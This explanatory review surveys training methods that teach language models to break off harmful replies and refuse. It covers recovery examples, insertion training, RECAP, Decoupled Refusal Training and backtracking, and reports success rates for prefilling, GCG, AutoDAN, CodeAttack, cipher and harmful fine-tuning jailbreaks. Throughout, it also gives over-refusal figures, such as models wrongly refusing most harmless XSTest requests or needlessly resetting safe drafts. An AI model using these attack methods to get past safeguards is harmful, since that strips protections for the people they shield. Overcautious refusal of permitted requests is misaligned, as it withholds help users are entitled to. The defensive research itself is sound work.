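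Across five models and six attacks that alter the request, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%. For prefilling with agreeable openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the average fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied much more between models. The rate was at most 5.5% for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but remained between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B, which alone accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 percentage points. The effect on over-refusal also varied. After training, Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more of the 50 harmless XSTest requests, while Gemma2-9B went from answering all of them to 76%.

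The three successes are further evidence against the strict claim that a model can't resist a harmful opening without recovery examples, at least for openings of up to 25 tokens. After the training, attacks that altered the request succeeded against Llama3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average, and removing all ten directions raised its rate of harmful answers to plain requests only from 0% to 1%. The model had several ways to refuse, but it still usually failed to refuse after an agreeable opening. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training that includes prefilling.

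### How much recovery examples need to teach

If a model already recognises harmful requests, recovery examples only need to teach it to act on that recognition after a reply has begun. They don't need to teach it a long list of dangerous subjects, which may explain why a few hundred examples can be enough.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models in the opposite direction, on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but their harm readings hardly changed. A small dataset can therefore change whether a model refuses harmful requests without changing whether it recognises them. An and colleagues' finding that models learn much about harm in pre-training also supports this.

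The small number of recovery examples needed doesn't prove that the model mainly had to learn when to act, because each example produces a large gradient whether or not the model recognises the harm. The model might also learn a cruder rule, such as stopping whenever its reply contains alarming words. A better test would be to train the model on recovery examples about a few kinds of harm and then prefill its replies about very different kinds. If it mainly needed to learn when to act, it should refuse on the new subjects too, without interrupting harmless replies.

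### Harm that appears only in the reply

Some requests show little sign of harm when the model begins its reply. A user might ask for a chapter of a novel set in a laboratory, and the reply might turn into [harmful instructions] only after several paragraphs. Refusing at the first token would be over-refusal in most such cases, so the model has to notice the harm while it writes.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using harmful and harmless conversations from two public collections, one of them focused on jailbreaks. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, the two groups overlapped immediately after the prompt. As the reply grew longer, they became easier to separate when the researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn and read the activations there, but harder to separate at the last token of the reply itself. A two-dimensional map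 discards most of the information in the activations, so they may still have contained an early sign of harm. But the overlap suggests that Kwon's clear readings at the end of the prompt depend partly on using plainly harmful requests.

Recovery examples built only from plainly harmful requests don't cover cases where a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful reply, because in those examples the request alone gives the model enough reason to refuse. Training for these cases would need requests that look harmless, with the refusal placed where the reply becomes harmful. It would also need similar requests with replies that stay harmless to the end, so that the model learns to respond to what it has written and doesn't become suspicious of a request because of details such as a novel's laboratory setting.

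## Training examples that begin harmfully and end in refusal

If safety training data lack replies that start harmfully and end in refusal, the most direct remedy is to write some. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Others have since extended the idea to newer models, to harmful text in the middle of a refusal, and to models that reason before they answer.

### Building a recovery example

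A developer starts with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Suppose $h$ is 180 tokens long and $r$ is 40.

1. Choose a length $k$ for the harmful prefix, say 12 tokens.
2. Keep the first 12 tokens of $h$ and discard the other 168.
3. Put those 12 tokens after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model treats them as its own words.
4. Add $r$ immediately after them, without a linking phrase.
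5. Compute the loss on the 40 tokens of $r$ only.

| Part | Text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | [harmful request] | No |
| Harmful prefix | [first 12 tokens of a harmful answer] | No |
| Refusal | I cannot fulfill your request. [rest of the refusal] | Yes |

If training raises the probability of "I" after the harmful prefix from 0.001 to 0.9, the thirteenth token of the harmful answer can have a probability of at most 0.1, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. This limit applies even though the loss has no term for that token.

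The harmful prefix must stay out of the loss because training makes every token in the loss more likely. An aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability, so including that token would produce one of the largest gradients in the example. The developer would then teach the model to start harmful answers as well as to abandon them, and whenever the model failed to abandon one, the user would get the whole answer.

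### The first test, on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Qi and colleagues trained the model to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term covers the safety examples. $D_H$ contains 256 triples of request, harmful answer and refusal, and $P_k$ is the rule for choosing the prefix length $k$. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The second term covers ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with replies written by the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on these replies teaches the new model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. Each update used 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones to implement the weight $\alpha = 0.2$.

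Ten passes through the 256 triples take only 160 updates. About 1,280 of the safety examples used in those updates have a harmful prefix, or about 13 for each prefix length.

The table gives attack success rates before and after training on these examples. The sampling attack generates many replies and keeps the most harmful one. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
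|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Memorising the training prefixes does not fully explain the model's improvement against prefilling. The test used new requests, and its harmful answers came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, while those used in training came from a jailbroken copy of Llama-2. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as expected if the training had changed predictions there.

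Helpfulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and some rose. But none of these tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could miss a rise in over-refusal.

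The researchers added recovery examples to a model that Meta had already aligned, because they didn't have Meta's training data or procedure. They called this approach "inherently sub-optimal" and planned to repeat the experiment by aligning a model from scratch. The results therefore show that recovery examples can repair an aligned model, but not how a model would behave if it had seen them from the start of its safety training.

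### Longer prefixes and larger shares

Qi and colleagues also varied the longest harmful prefix used in training. These are the success rates of prefilling attacks:

| Longest prefix in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
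| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training on recovery examples only partly generalises to prefixes longer than those the model has seen. After training on prefixes of up to 5 tokens, the model resisted 5-token attacks well but was only moderately better than before against 40-token ones. Training on prefixes of up to 25 tokens helped against longer attacks, and the model trained on up to 100 tokens still did well at 160. This suggests that the examples don't teach a general rule that the model may refuse at any point, since a few short prefixes should then have been enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of such training fades at much greater depths.

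Increasing the share of safety examples with a harmful prefix from 25% to 100% lowered the success rate of 40-token attacks from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.2% to 48.7%. Even with a prefix in every safety example, the model still refused plain harmful requests, probably because Meta's training had already taught it to.

### Fine-tuning the repaired model

Recovery examples give much less protection against someone who can train the model further. Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on the repaired model and measured how often it then gave harmful answers:

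| Data used for further fine-tuning | Original model | Model trained on recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.8% |

The improvement for harmless data matters in practice because a company that adapts a model to its own work usually doesn't want to remove the refusals. But 55.2% is still a failure, and anyone with the weights of an open model can run this attack. Its success isn't surprising, since harmful fine-tuning data raise the probability of harmful tokens throughout the reply, including at the positions where recovery examples had lowered it.

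Limiting how much the first five tokens of a response can change during fine-tuning protects a model much better than recovery examples do, and combining the two brought no consistent further gain. With the limit and the gradual start to training, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6% for the original model and 5.2% for the repaired one. Only whoever runs the fine-tuning can impose the limit, so it helps a company that offers fine-tuning as a service but doesn't protect an open model.

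### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues argue that a model should learn to break off harmful text wherever it occurs, and that depth, counted from the start of the reply, is the wrong target. A model can refuse for many tokens and still continue a harmful passage that appears later. They attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency to continue whatever text is already there.

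Their training method also uses triples. It cuts the refusal at 32 random points and adds the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer at each, which gives 32 damaged replies. It then scores each damaged reply $\tau$ by how strongly the model prefers to continue the harmful text:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(\text{next } T \text{ harmful tokens} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{c}\,\frac{1}{|c|}\log p_\theta(c \mid \tau)$$

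Here $c$ ranges over four phrases that could restart the refusal, such as "I'm sorry". If the harmful continuation at one point averages a log-probability of −0.5 per token and the most likely restart averages −2.5, the score is 2.0. If the averages at another point are −0.9 and −1.2, the score is 0.3. Training uses the damaged reply with the highest score and teaches the model to write the refusal from there. As the model improves, its weakest point moves, so the training examples change too.

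Lyu and colleagues gave three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on the same 256 triples. One copy learned from ordinary refusals, one from recovery examples and one from the worst insertion points. They then tested the models with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, placed either at a random point in a refusal or at the start of the reply. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

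| Position of the harmful passage | Further training | 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a refusal | Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| | Recovery examples | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| | Worst insertion points | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Start of the reply | Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| | Recovery examples | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
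| | Worst insertion points | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |

Recovery examples help even when the harmful passage appears in a position they never covered. With a 25-token passage inside a refusal, they reduce the attack success rate from 76.6% to 18.4%. The model therefore learns something more general than how to recover at the start of a reply. The remaining success rate is still sizeable, but insertion training eliminates most of it. On plain prefilling, the two methods perform about equally, with recovery examples slightly ahead on short passages.

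The comparison may be a little unfair to recovery examples. Lyu and colleagues gave every recovery example a harmful prefix of exactly 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length and mixed in ordinary refusals. More varied training might have generalized better to harmful passages in the middle of a refusal. Insertion training also differs from recovery training in both moving the harmful passage and searching for the worst position. Without a fourth model trained on one random insertion point per example, we can't tell whether the search was worth the extra computation.

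The scoring only checks for refusal phrases, so a model that dropped the harmful text and resumed explaining why it wouldn't help could also count as a failure. This affects all three models, but perhaps not equally, since insertion training specifically teaches the model to restart its refusal from the beginning.

An attacker who controls the reply can put harmful text wherever it works best. It is therefore more informative to compare the higher of the two average success rates for each model. Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it with the settings they had used for Llama-2, and their figures give these maxima:

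| Model | Further training | 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery examples | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| | Worst insertion points | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery examples | 18.3% | 23.7% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| | Worst insertion points | 1.9% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Recovery examples | 13.2% | 17.0% | 23.3% | 24.8% |
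| | Worst insertion points | 13.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% | 29.2% |

Insertion training makes the two Llama models clearly harder to attack. It does not do the same for Gemma, which becomes harder to attack in the middle of a refusal but easier to attack at the start of a reply, so an attacker can switch to prefilling. The objection to targeting only depth seems right, but a method that covers the middle of a reply still needs enough training examples that cover the beginning. Mixing the two kinds of example would be an obvious next step.

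Insertion training also reduced the success rate of GCG against Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests. This isn't directly comparable with the 18% to 19% that Qi and colleagues reported after recovery training, because the two tests used different requests and different versions of the attack. Lyu and colleagues compared insertion training only with the original model here, so their result doesn't show which kind of training resists GCG better.

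### Recovery in newer training methods

Later methods tend to combine recovery examples with other techniques. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on these examples and added a second loss that directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer. They regard Qi and colleagues' method as ordinary supervised fine-tuning with extra data. They report that their own combined objective makes models more resistant to prefilling and several other attacks.

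A variant of their method also gives some refusal tokens more weight in the loss. The weight of a token is

$$w = \left(\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the token's probability under an ideally safe model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\tau$ controls how widely the weights vary. If "However" has a probability of 0.3 under the safe model and 0.003 under the reference model, its weight is 100 when $\tau$ is 1 and 10 when $\tau$ is 2. A word with the same probability under both models has a weight of 1. This concentrates the training on words that shift a reply from harmful content to refusal. No ideally safe model exists, so the researchers suggest using a model trained with DPO instead. They criticise DPO for teaching refusals too weakly, but a model trained with it may still be good enough to identify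 the important words.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) mixes recovery examples with ordinary refusals and harmless instructions. It also randomly removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction.

The largest change is the move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before their final answer. If someone inserts unsafe reasoning at the start of that chain, these models often follow it to a harmful answer. The paper's method, RECAP, therefore starts some training replies with flawed reasoning from another model and rewards the model being trained for a good final answer. As with recovery examples, only the tokens after the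 inserted text affect the weights.

The algorithm they used generates several replies to each request and compares their rewards. Reply $i$ with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that eight replies all start with the same unsafe reasoning, and two of them recover and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Inserting the bad opening therefore supplies the recoveries that ordinary reinforcement learning hardly ever samples, provided that the model recovers at least occasionally. If all eight replies fail, the algorithm discards the request.

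Peng and colleagues trained two models that DeepSeek had made by teaching Llama-8B and Qwen-14B to imitate its own reasoning model. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the same requests without inserted reasoning. These are the shares of final answers to StrongREJECT requests that GPT-4o judged unsafe:

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With inserted reasoning |
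|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, plain requests | 42.2% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-8B, unsafe reasoning inserted | 55.0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-14B, plain requests | 31.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-14B, unsafe reasoning inserted | 50.8% | 19.5% | 1.9% |

In the Qwen rows, both kinds of training made the model equally safe on plain requests. After a harmful prefix, however, the model still gave an unsafe answer about a fifth of the time if its training lacked examples that begin harmfully and end in refusal. With those examples, the rate was below 2%.

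RECAP also trains models not to refuse harmless requests. It inserts reasoning that argues for a refusal after some harmless requests and rewards the model for answering anyway. On the harmless requests in XSTest, the Llama model's helpfulness score was 91.9% with this training and 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The Qwen model scored 96.8% either way. A developer worried that recovery training will make a model interrupt harmless replies could add examples like these.

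Safety improved as the inserted reasoning grew from 100 to 500 words, then declined at 700. When every harmful request in training came with unsafe reasoning, the model did not learn to start reasoning safely on its own. Llama-2-7B-Chat did not have this problem when all its safety examples had harmful prefixes, but it could already refuse reliably before that training. A developer aligning a model from scratch should probably keep a good share of ordinary refusals, such as the half that Peng and colleagues settled on.

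### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attacks weren't designed to beat it. The GCG results for Llama-2 are a partial exception, because Qi and colleagues ran the search again on the model after recovery training, with full access to its weights. But they still searched only for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. Recovery training makes such an opening less likely to lead to a harmful answer, so an attacker who knew about the training would change the goal of the search. The 18% to 19% success rates may therefore understate what that attacker could achieve. The researchers say that their methods may not withstand future attacks of this kind.

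The test that inserts harmful text into a refusal comes closer because Lyu and colleagues designed it to exploit what recovery examples leave out. They found a weakness, but in their own version of the training.

Peng and colleagues designed two attacks on models trained with RECAP. The first replaced the model's entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, leaving no room to reconsider before the final answer. Unsafe answers rose to 1.9% for the Llama model and 3.5% for the Qwen model, compared with 29.7% and 26.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The second attack let the model recover, told it to disregard everything so far, and inserted the same unsafe reasoning again. After three rounds, 2.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 30.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

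These results are good, but the researchers who proposed RECAP chose both attacks, which resemble the training because they place unsafe text in the model's reasoning. RECAP also helped against attacks that change only the request, which is better evidence that it generalizes. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as programming tasks, the Llama model trained with RECAP gave unsafe answers 15% to 21% of the time, depending on the disguise, compared with 37% to 48% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A reasoning model has a chance to work out what the user wants before it answers a disguised request, which may be why recovery training helps more here than it did with Llama-2.

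All these replications used open models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. They make it likely that recovery training works on more than one old model, but they don't show how well it would protect the largest models.

### Where the harmful answers come from

Recovery examples need harmful text, which aligned models normally won't write. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to stop refusing, then had it answer their 256 harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues worked on a larger scale. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small existing set of harmful answers, used it to generate many more, and checked the results by hand.

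This method leaves the developer with a collection of harmful answers and a model that will write more of them, and the developer has to secure both. People may also have to read the answers. If the collection leaks, it could help the people the training is meant to stop, and the risk grows with the ability of the model that wrote it. Researchers who share their data so that others can check their work also have to share the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues released their triples, so Lyu and colleagues could train on the same ones.

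Developers can reduce the risk by keeping less of each answer. If the longest prefix used in training is 100 tokens, they can delete everything after the hundredth token, which leaves at most 25,600 harmful tokens for 256 requests. Cutting the prefixes to 5 tokens would remove nearly all the dangerous content, but the earlier results show it would also remove most of the protection against longer attacks.

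Developers can also use a weaker model to write the harmful text. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with unsafe reasoning from either a 7-billion-weight Qwen model or a 1-billion-weight Llama model. When they inserted unsafe reasoning in the test, 0.3% of the final answers were unsafe in both cases, compared with 19.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training text apparently doesn't have to come from a capable model or one in the same family, and the researchers suggest generating it once and reusing it for many models. A developer might then never need to remove the refusals from its most capable model. It is less clear that this would work for subjects such as biological weapons, where a small model's harmful answers may be too vague or mistaken to resemble what a much more capable model would write.

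## Training a model to refuse at any point in its reply

A recovery example shows a model switching from harmful text to a refusal at only one point in the reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* argues that one switch per example is too few to teach a model to stop reliably. Its method, Decoupled Refusal Training, keeps the recovery examples and adds a loss term that covers every position in the harmful answer. Two related methods from the same year also train models to turn back from harmful text. One lets the model discard what it has written, and the other rewards it for turning back early.

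### One turn against ten

For a request $x$ with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first part is the loss on a recovery example, with the prefix length $k$ chosen at random between zero and the full length of the harmful answer. The second part trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, instead of the answer's next token.

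Suppose the harmful answer is ten tokens long and $k$ is 4. The first part trains the model to turn to a refusal once, after the fourth token. The second part trains it to write "sorry" after each number of harmful tokens from 0 to 9, which makes ten turns. If the model initially gives "sorry" a probability of 0.01 at each of these points, the single turn adds about 4.6 to the loss and the ten turns add about 46. With a 200-token answer, the ratio would be 200 to one. The extra turns need little extra computation because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in a single pass.

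The second part doesn't include the rest of the refusal, but this may not be necessary. Even base models usually continue a refusal once it has started, and the first part gives the model some practice at writing a whole refusal after harmful text.

### Tests on Llama 3 and Mistral

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B and 8×7B. They started from base models so that other companies' instruction training wouldn't affect the results. The 60,000 ordinary examples came from a public instruction dataset. Each of the 3,000 harmful instructions had a refusal from GPT-3.5-Turbo and a harmful answer from a copy of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply.

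They tested the larger models with six attacks, and people graded the replies. Four of the attacks need only the ability to send requests:

- CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task.
- PAIR has another language model reword the request repeatedly.
- JailbreakChat uses jailbreak prompts from the internet.
- SelfCipher tells the model to communicate in a cipher and gives it examples of harmful replies.

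The other two attacks need more access to the model. AutoDAN automatically varies human-written jailbreak prompts. CompletingAttack removes the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, so the model treats the request as text to continue.

For LLaMA3-70B, the average attack success rate was 70.6% after ordinary refusal training and 8.8% after Decoupled Refusal Training. For Mistral 8×7B, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports a fall in the average from 79.1% to 8.7%, but the six rates it lists for that model average 77.1% and 12.6%, which is still a large improvement.

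The method also helped LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. The average success rate of attacks on it fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, and CodeAttack's success rate fell from 80.5% to 5.5%. Although all the safety examples were in English, the trained LLaMA3-70B gave harmful answers to only 1% to 3% of crime-related requests in each of five languages.

### What each part of the loss contributes

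The researchers also trained LLaMA3-70B with each part of the loss separately. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Adding harmful prefixes | Adding "sorry" at every position | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| JailbreakChat | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
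| **Average of these four** | **63.6%** | **55.8%** | **17.6%** | **11.8%** |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| **Average of these two** | **84.5%** | **30.5%** | **8.5%** | **3.0%** |

Qi and colleagues wanted to know how recovery examples would work in a model aligned from scratch, and the column for harmful prefixes comes close to showing this. Recovery examples helped a great deal against CompletingAttack and AutoDAN and moderately against SelfCipher, but did not help against CodeAttack or PAIR. The two-point rise for PAIR is only one extra harmful reply, since that test used 50 requests.

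Even if missing examples explain shallow refusals, adding them did not stop every attack. The recovery examples showed refusals after harmful openings of every length, yet attacks that disguise a request worked as well as before. In CodeAttack, the harmful request emerges only as the model completes the code, so the model has to notice the harm and stop well into its reply. Training with "sorry" at every position made the model much more likely to do so.

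It is less clear why the second part works so much better. The researchers attribute this to the greater number of turns, but the second part also gives the word "sorry" far more weight in the loss. A useful control would cut each harmful answer at many points and train on a full refusal after each cut. Another would keep one turn per answer but multiply its weight. Without such controls, we can't separate the benefit of training at many positions from a general increase in the model's tendency to apologise.

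The positions of the refusals suggest that the model learned to refuse partway through a reply. After ordinary training, about 20% of the refusals in safe replies came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% for the three other versions. Words of refusal appeared after the thirtieth token in 22.3% of responses from models trained with the second part. A model that had only become more suspicious of requests would have refused at the start more often.

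The researchers also tried an attack aimed at the method itself, prefilling each reply with an apology followed by a promise to give the answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request, which rules out one easy way around a defence built on the word "sorry". However, they wrote a single fixed opening instead of searching for the most effective one, and they caution that adaptive attacks remain a risk.

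### Preference training on the same data

Unlike ordinary refusal training, Decoupled Refusal Training uses a full harmful answer to every harmful request. Its advantage might therefore come from having harmful answers in the training data, rather than from teaching the model to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal. To check this, the researchers trained LLaMA3-70B with DPO on the same refusals and harmful answers.

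DPO reduced the average attack success rate only from 70.6% to 60.9%, compared with 8.8% for Decoupled Refusal Training. Its largest reduction was against SelfCipher, from 51.5% to 17.5%, perhaps because that attack puts examples of harmful replies in the prompt and DPO had taught the model to avoid such text. DPO did not help against CodeAttack, which succeeded 87.5% of the time. Including harmful answers in the training data is evidently not enough by itself to prevent these attacks, at least when the model sees those answers only as whole replies to reject.

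Better preference training, such as Kumar and colleagues' staged version of DPO, might narrow the gap, although some prefilling attacks still succeeded against models trained that way.

The strongest rival method, which trains a model to rank safety rules above a user's instructions, averaged about 40%. The comparison also lists Qi and colleagues' recovery examples as a separate method, but their six rates are identical to those in the harmful-prefix column, so they shouldn't count as a second test.

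### The price in harmless requests refused

The trained LLaMA3-70B wrongly refused 64.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary refusal training. This increase barely showed in the paper's helpfulness tests, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions. The average score on those tests fell from 81.9 to 81.4.

The second part of the loss probably contributes to over-refusal. It trains the model to say "sorry" even after the first word or two of a harmful answer, when the reply may still look like the start of a harmless one. It also gives the model many more places to stop. If the habit spread to harmless replies on alarming subjects, and the model had a 0.1% chance of apologising at each token, it would interrupt about 26% of otherwise good 300-token replies. The ablation gives only attack success rates for the separate parts,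 so it doesn't show how much each contributes to over-refusal.

Adding 200 examples from XSTest to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0%, slightly below its original level. The average attack success rate rose by half, from 8.8% to 13.2%, but remained far below 70.6%. The researchers measured over-refusal on the remaining XSTest requests, so the added training examples and the test requests came from the same collection. Over-refusal might fall less on harmless requests written by other people. A better test would take the borderline training examples from one source and the test requests from another.

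The correction shows that the method doesn't have to triple over-refusal. A developer who trains a model to stop partway through a reply and refuse also needs to give it examples of replies it should finish.

### A token that discards the reply

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token when a reply becomes unsafe and then start again. The software deletes everything up to and including that token before returning the reply. The model still has the deleted text in its context while it writes the second attempt, which may help it write a safer one.

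Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the reset token and a safe reply after a harmful prefix. The researchers try prefixes of random lengths until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, classifies one as unsafe, so that the example contains enough harmful text to recognise. As with recovery examples, the loss excludes the prefix.

They then use DPO to teach the model when to reset. In the main type of pair, the rejected reply is the whole harmful answer $h$, and the preferred one starts with the same first $k$ tokens, then has the reset token $\rho$ and a safe reply $r$. DPO compares how much training has changed the log-probability of each reply. The shared opening cancels, leaving

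$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\rho, r \mid x, h_{\le k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\rho, r \mid x, h_{\le k})} \;-\; \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. The model therefore learns to prefer resetting to continuing after the harmful opening, without becoming more likely to write that opening. Ordinary safety pairs, in which both replies start from the bare request, can't teach this.

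The harmful answers were the rejected replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, so nobody had to build a model to write them. Zhang, Chi and colleagues kept only pairs in which Llama Guard 2 judged the preferred reply safe and the rejected one unsafe. This removed about 90% of the data, which is consistent with Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that the dataset was messy. The final training set contained 1,367 of the filtered pairs and 12,260 ordinary ones.

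They compared backtracking with ordinary training on the same data, starting from base models. The first row of the table gives the share of unsafe replies to 1,033 plain harmful requests, and the others give attack success rates:

| Test | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, backtracking | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
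| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Version of GCG designed to prevent resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

These gains depended on the preference stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, prefilling success against Llama fell from 85.6% to 25.2%, but GCG's success rate fell only from 65.5% to 60.5%. The model had learned to reset after the kind of harmful prefix it saw in training, but it rarely reset when a GCG prompt led it to write the harmful text itself. In the ablation of Decoupled Refusal Training, supervised recovery examples also barely reduced the success of some attacks that alter the request.

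Backtracking also reduces the risk from repeated sampling. When the researchers drew ten replies to each plain request, ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe reply for 66% of requests, and the backtracking version did so for 16%. For Gemma, the figures were over 80% and 39%. The rates with backtracking are much lower, but still too high for the models to be relied on.

The attack designed to prevent resets searches for a string that encourages a harmful answer and makes the reset token unlikely at every position. This is harder than getting the model to start by agreeing, and the attack did only about as well as ordinary GCG despite using roughly four times GCG's default amount of computation. AutoDAN did better than either, although it wasn't designed with backtracking in mind. The researchers suggest that its long, human-sounding prompts differ too much from the training requests. An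 attacker could try combining such prompts with a search that suppresses resets, so the 21% and 27.5% are probably not upper limits.

Llama Guard 2 both chose the training prefixes and labelled the safety results, so some of the improvement may reflect a model that learned to match the classifier's labels. The ordinary models also trained on data that Llama Guard 2 had filtered, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

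### Resets that were not needed

Llama reset in 49.9% of its replies to plain harmful requests, although the ordinary version gave unsafe replies to only 5.2% of them. Some of these resets discarded drafts that were already safe. In one example, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and then declined again at greater length.

The training gave the model little reason to avoid needless resets. In the pairs meant to discourage them, the preferred reply is safe, and the rejected one starts safely, resets and then becomes harmful. A model can learn to avoid the rejected reply by staying safe after the reset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues considered pairs in which the rejected reply was safe both before and after the reset, which would penalise the reset itself, but they didn't test them.

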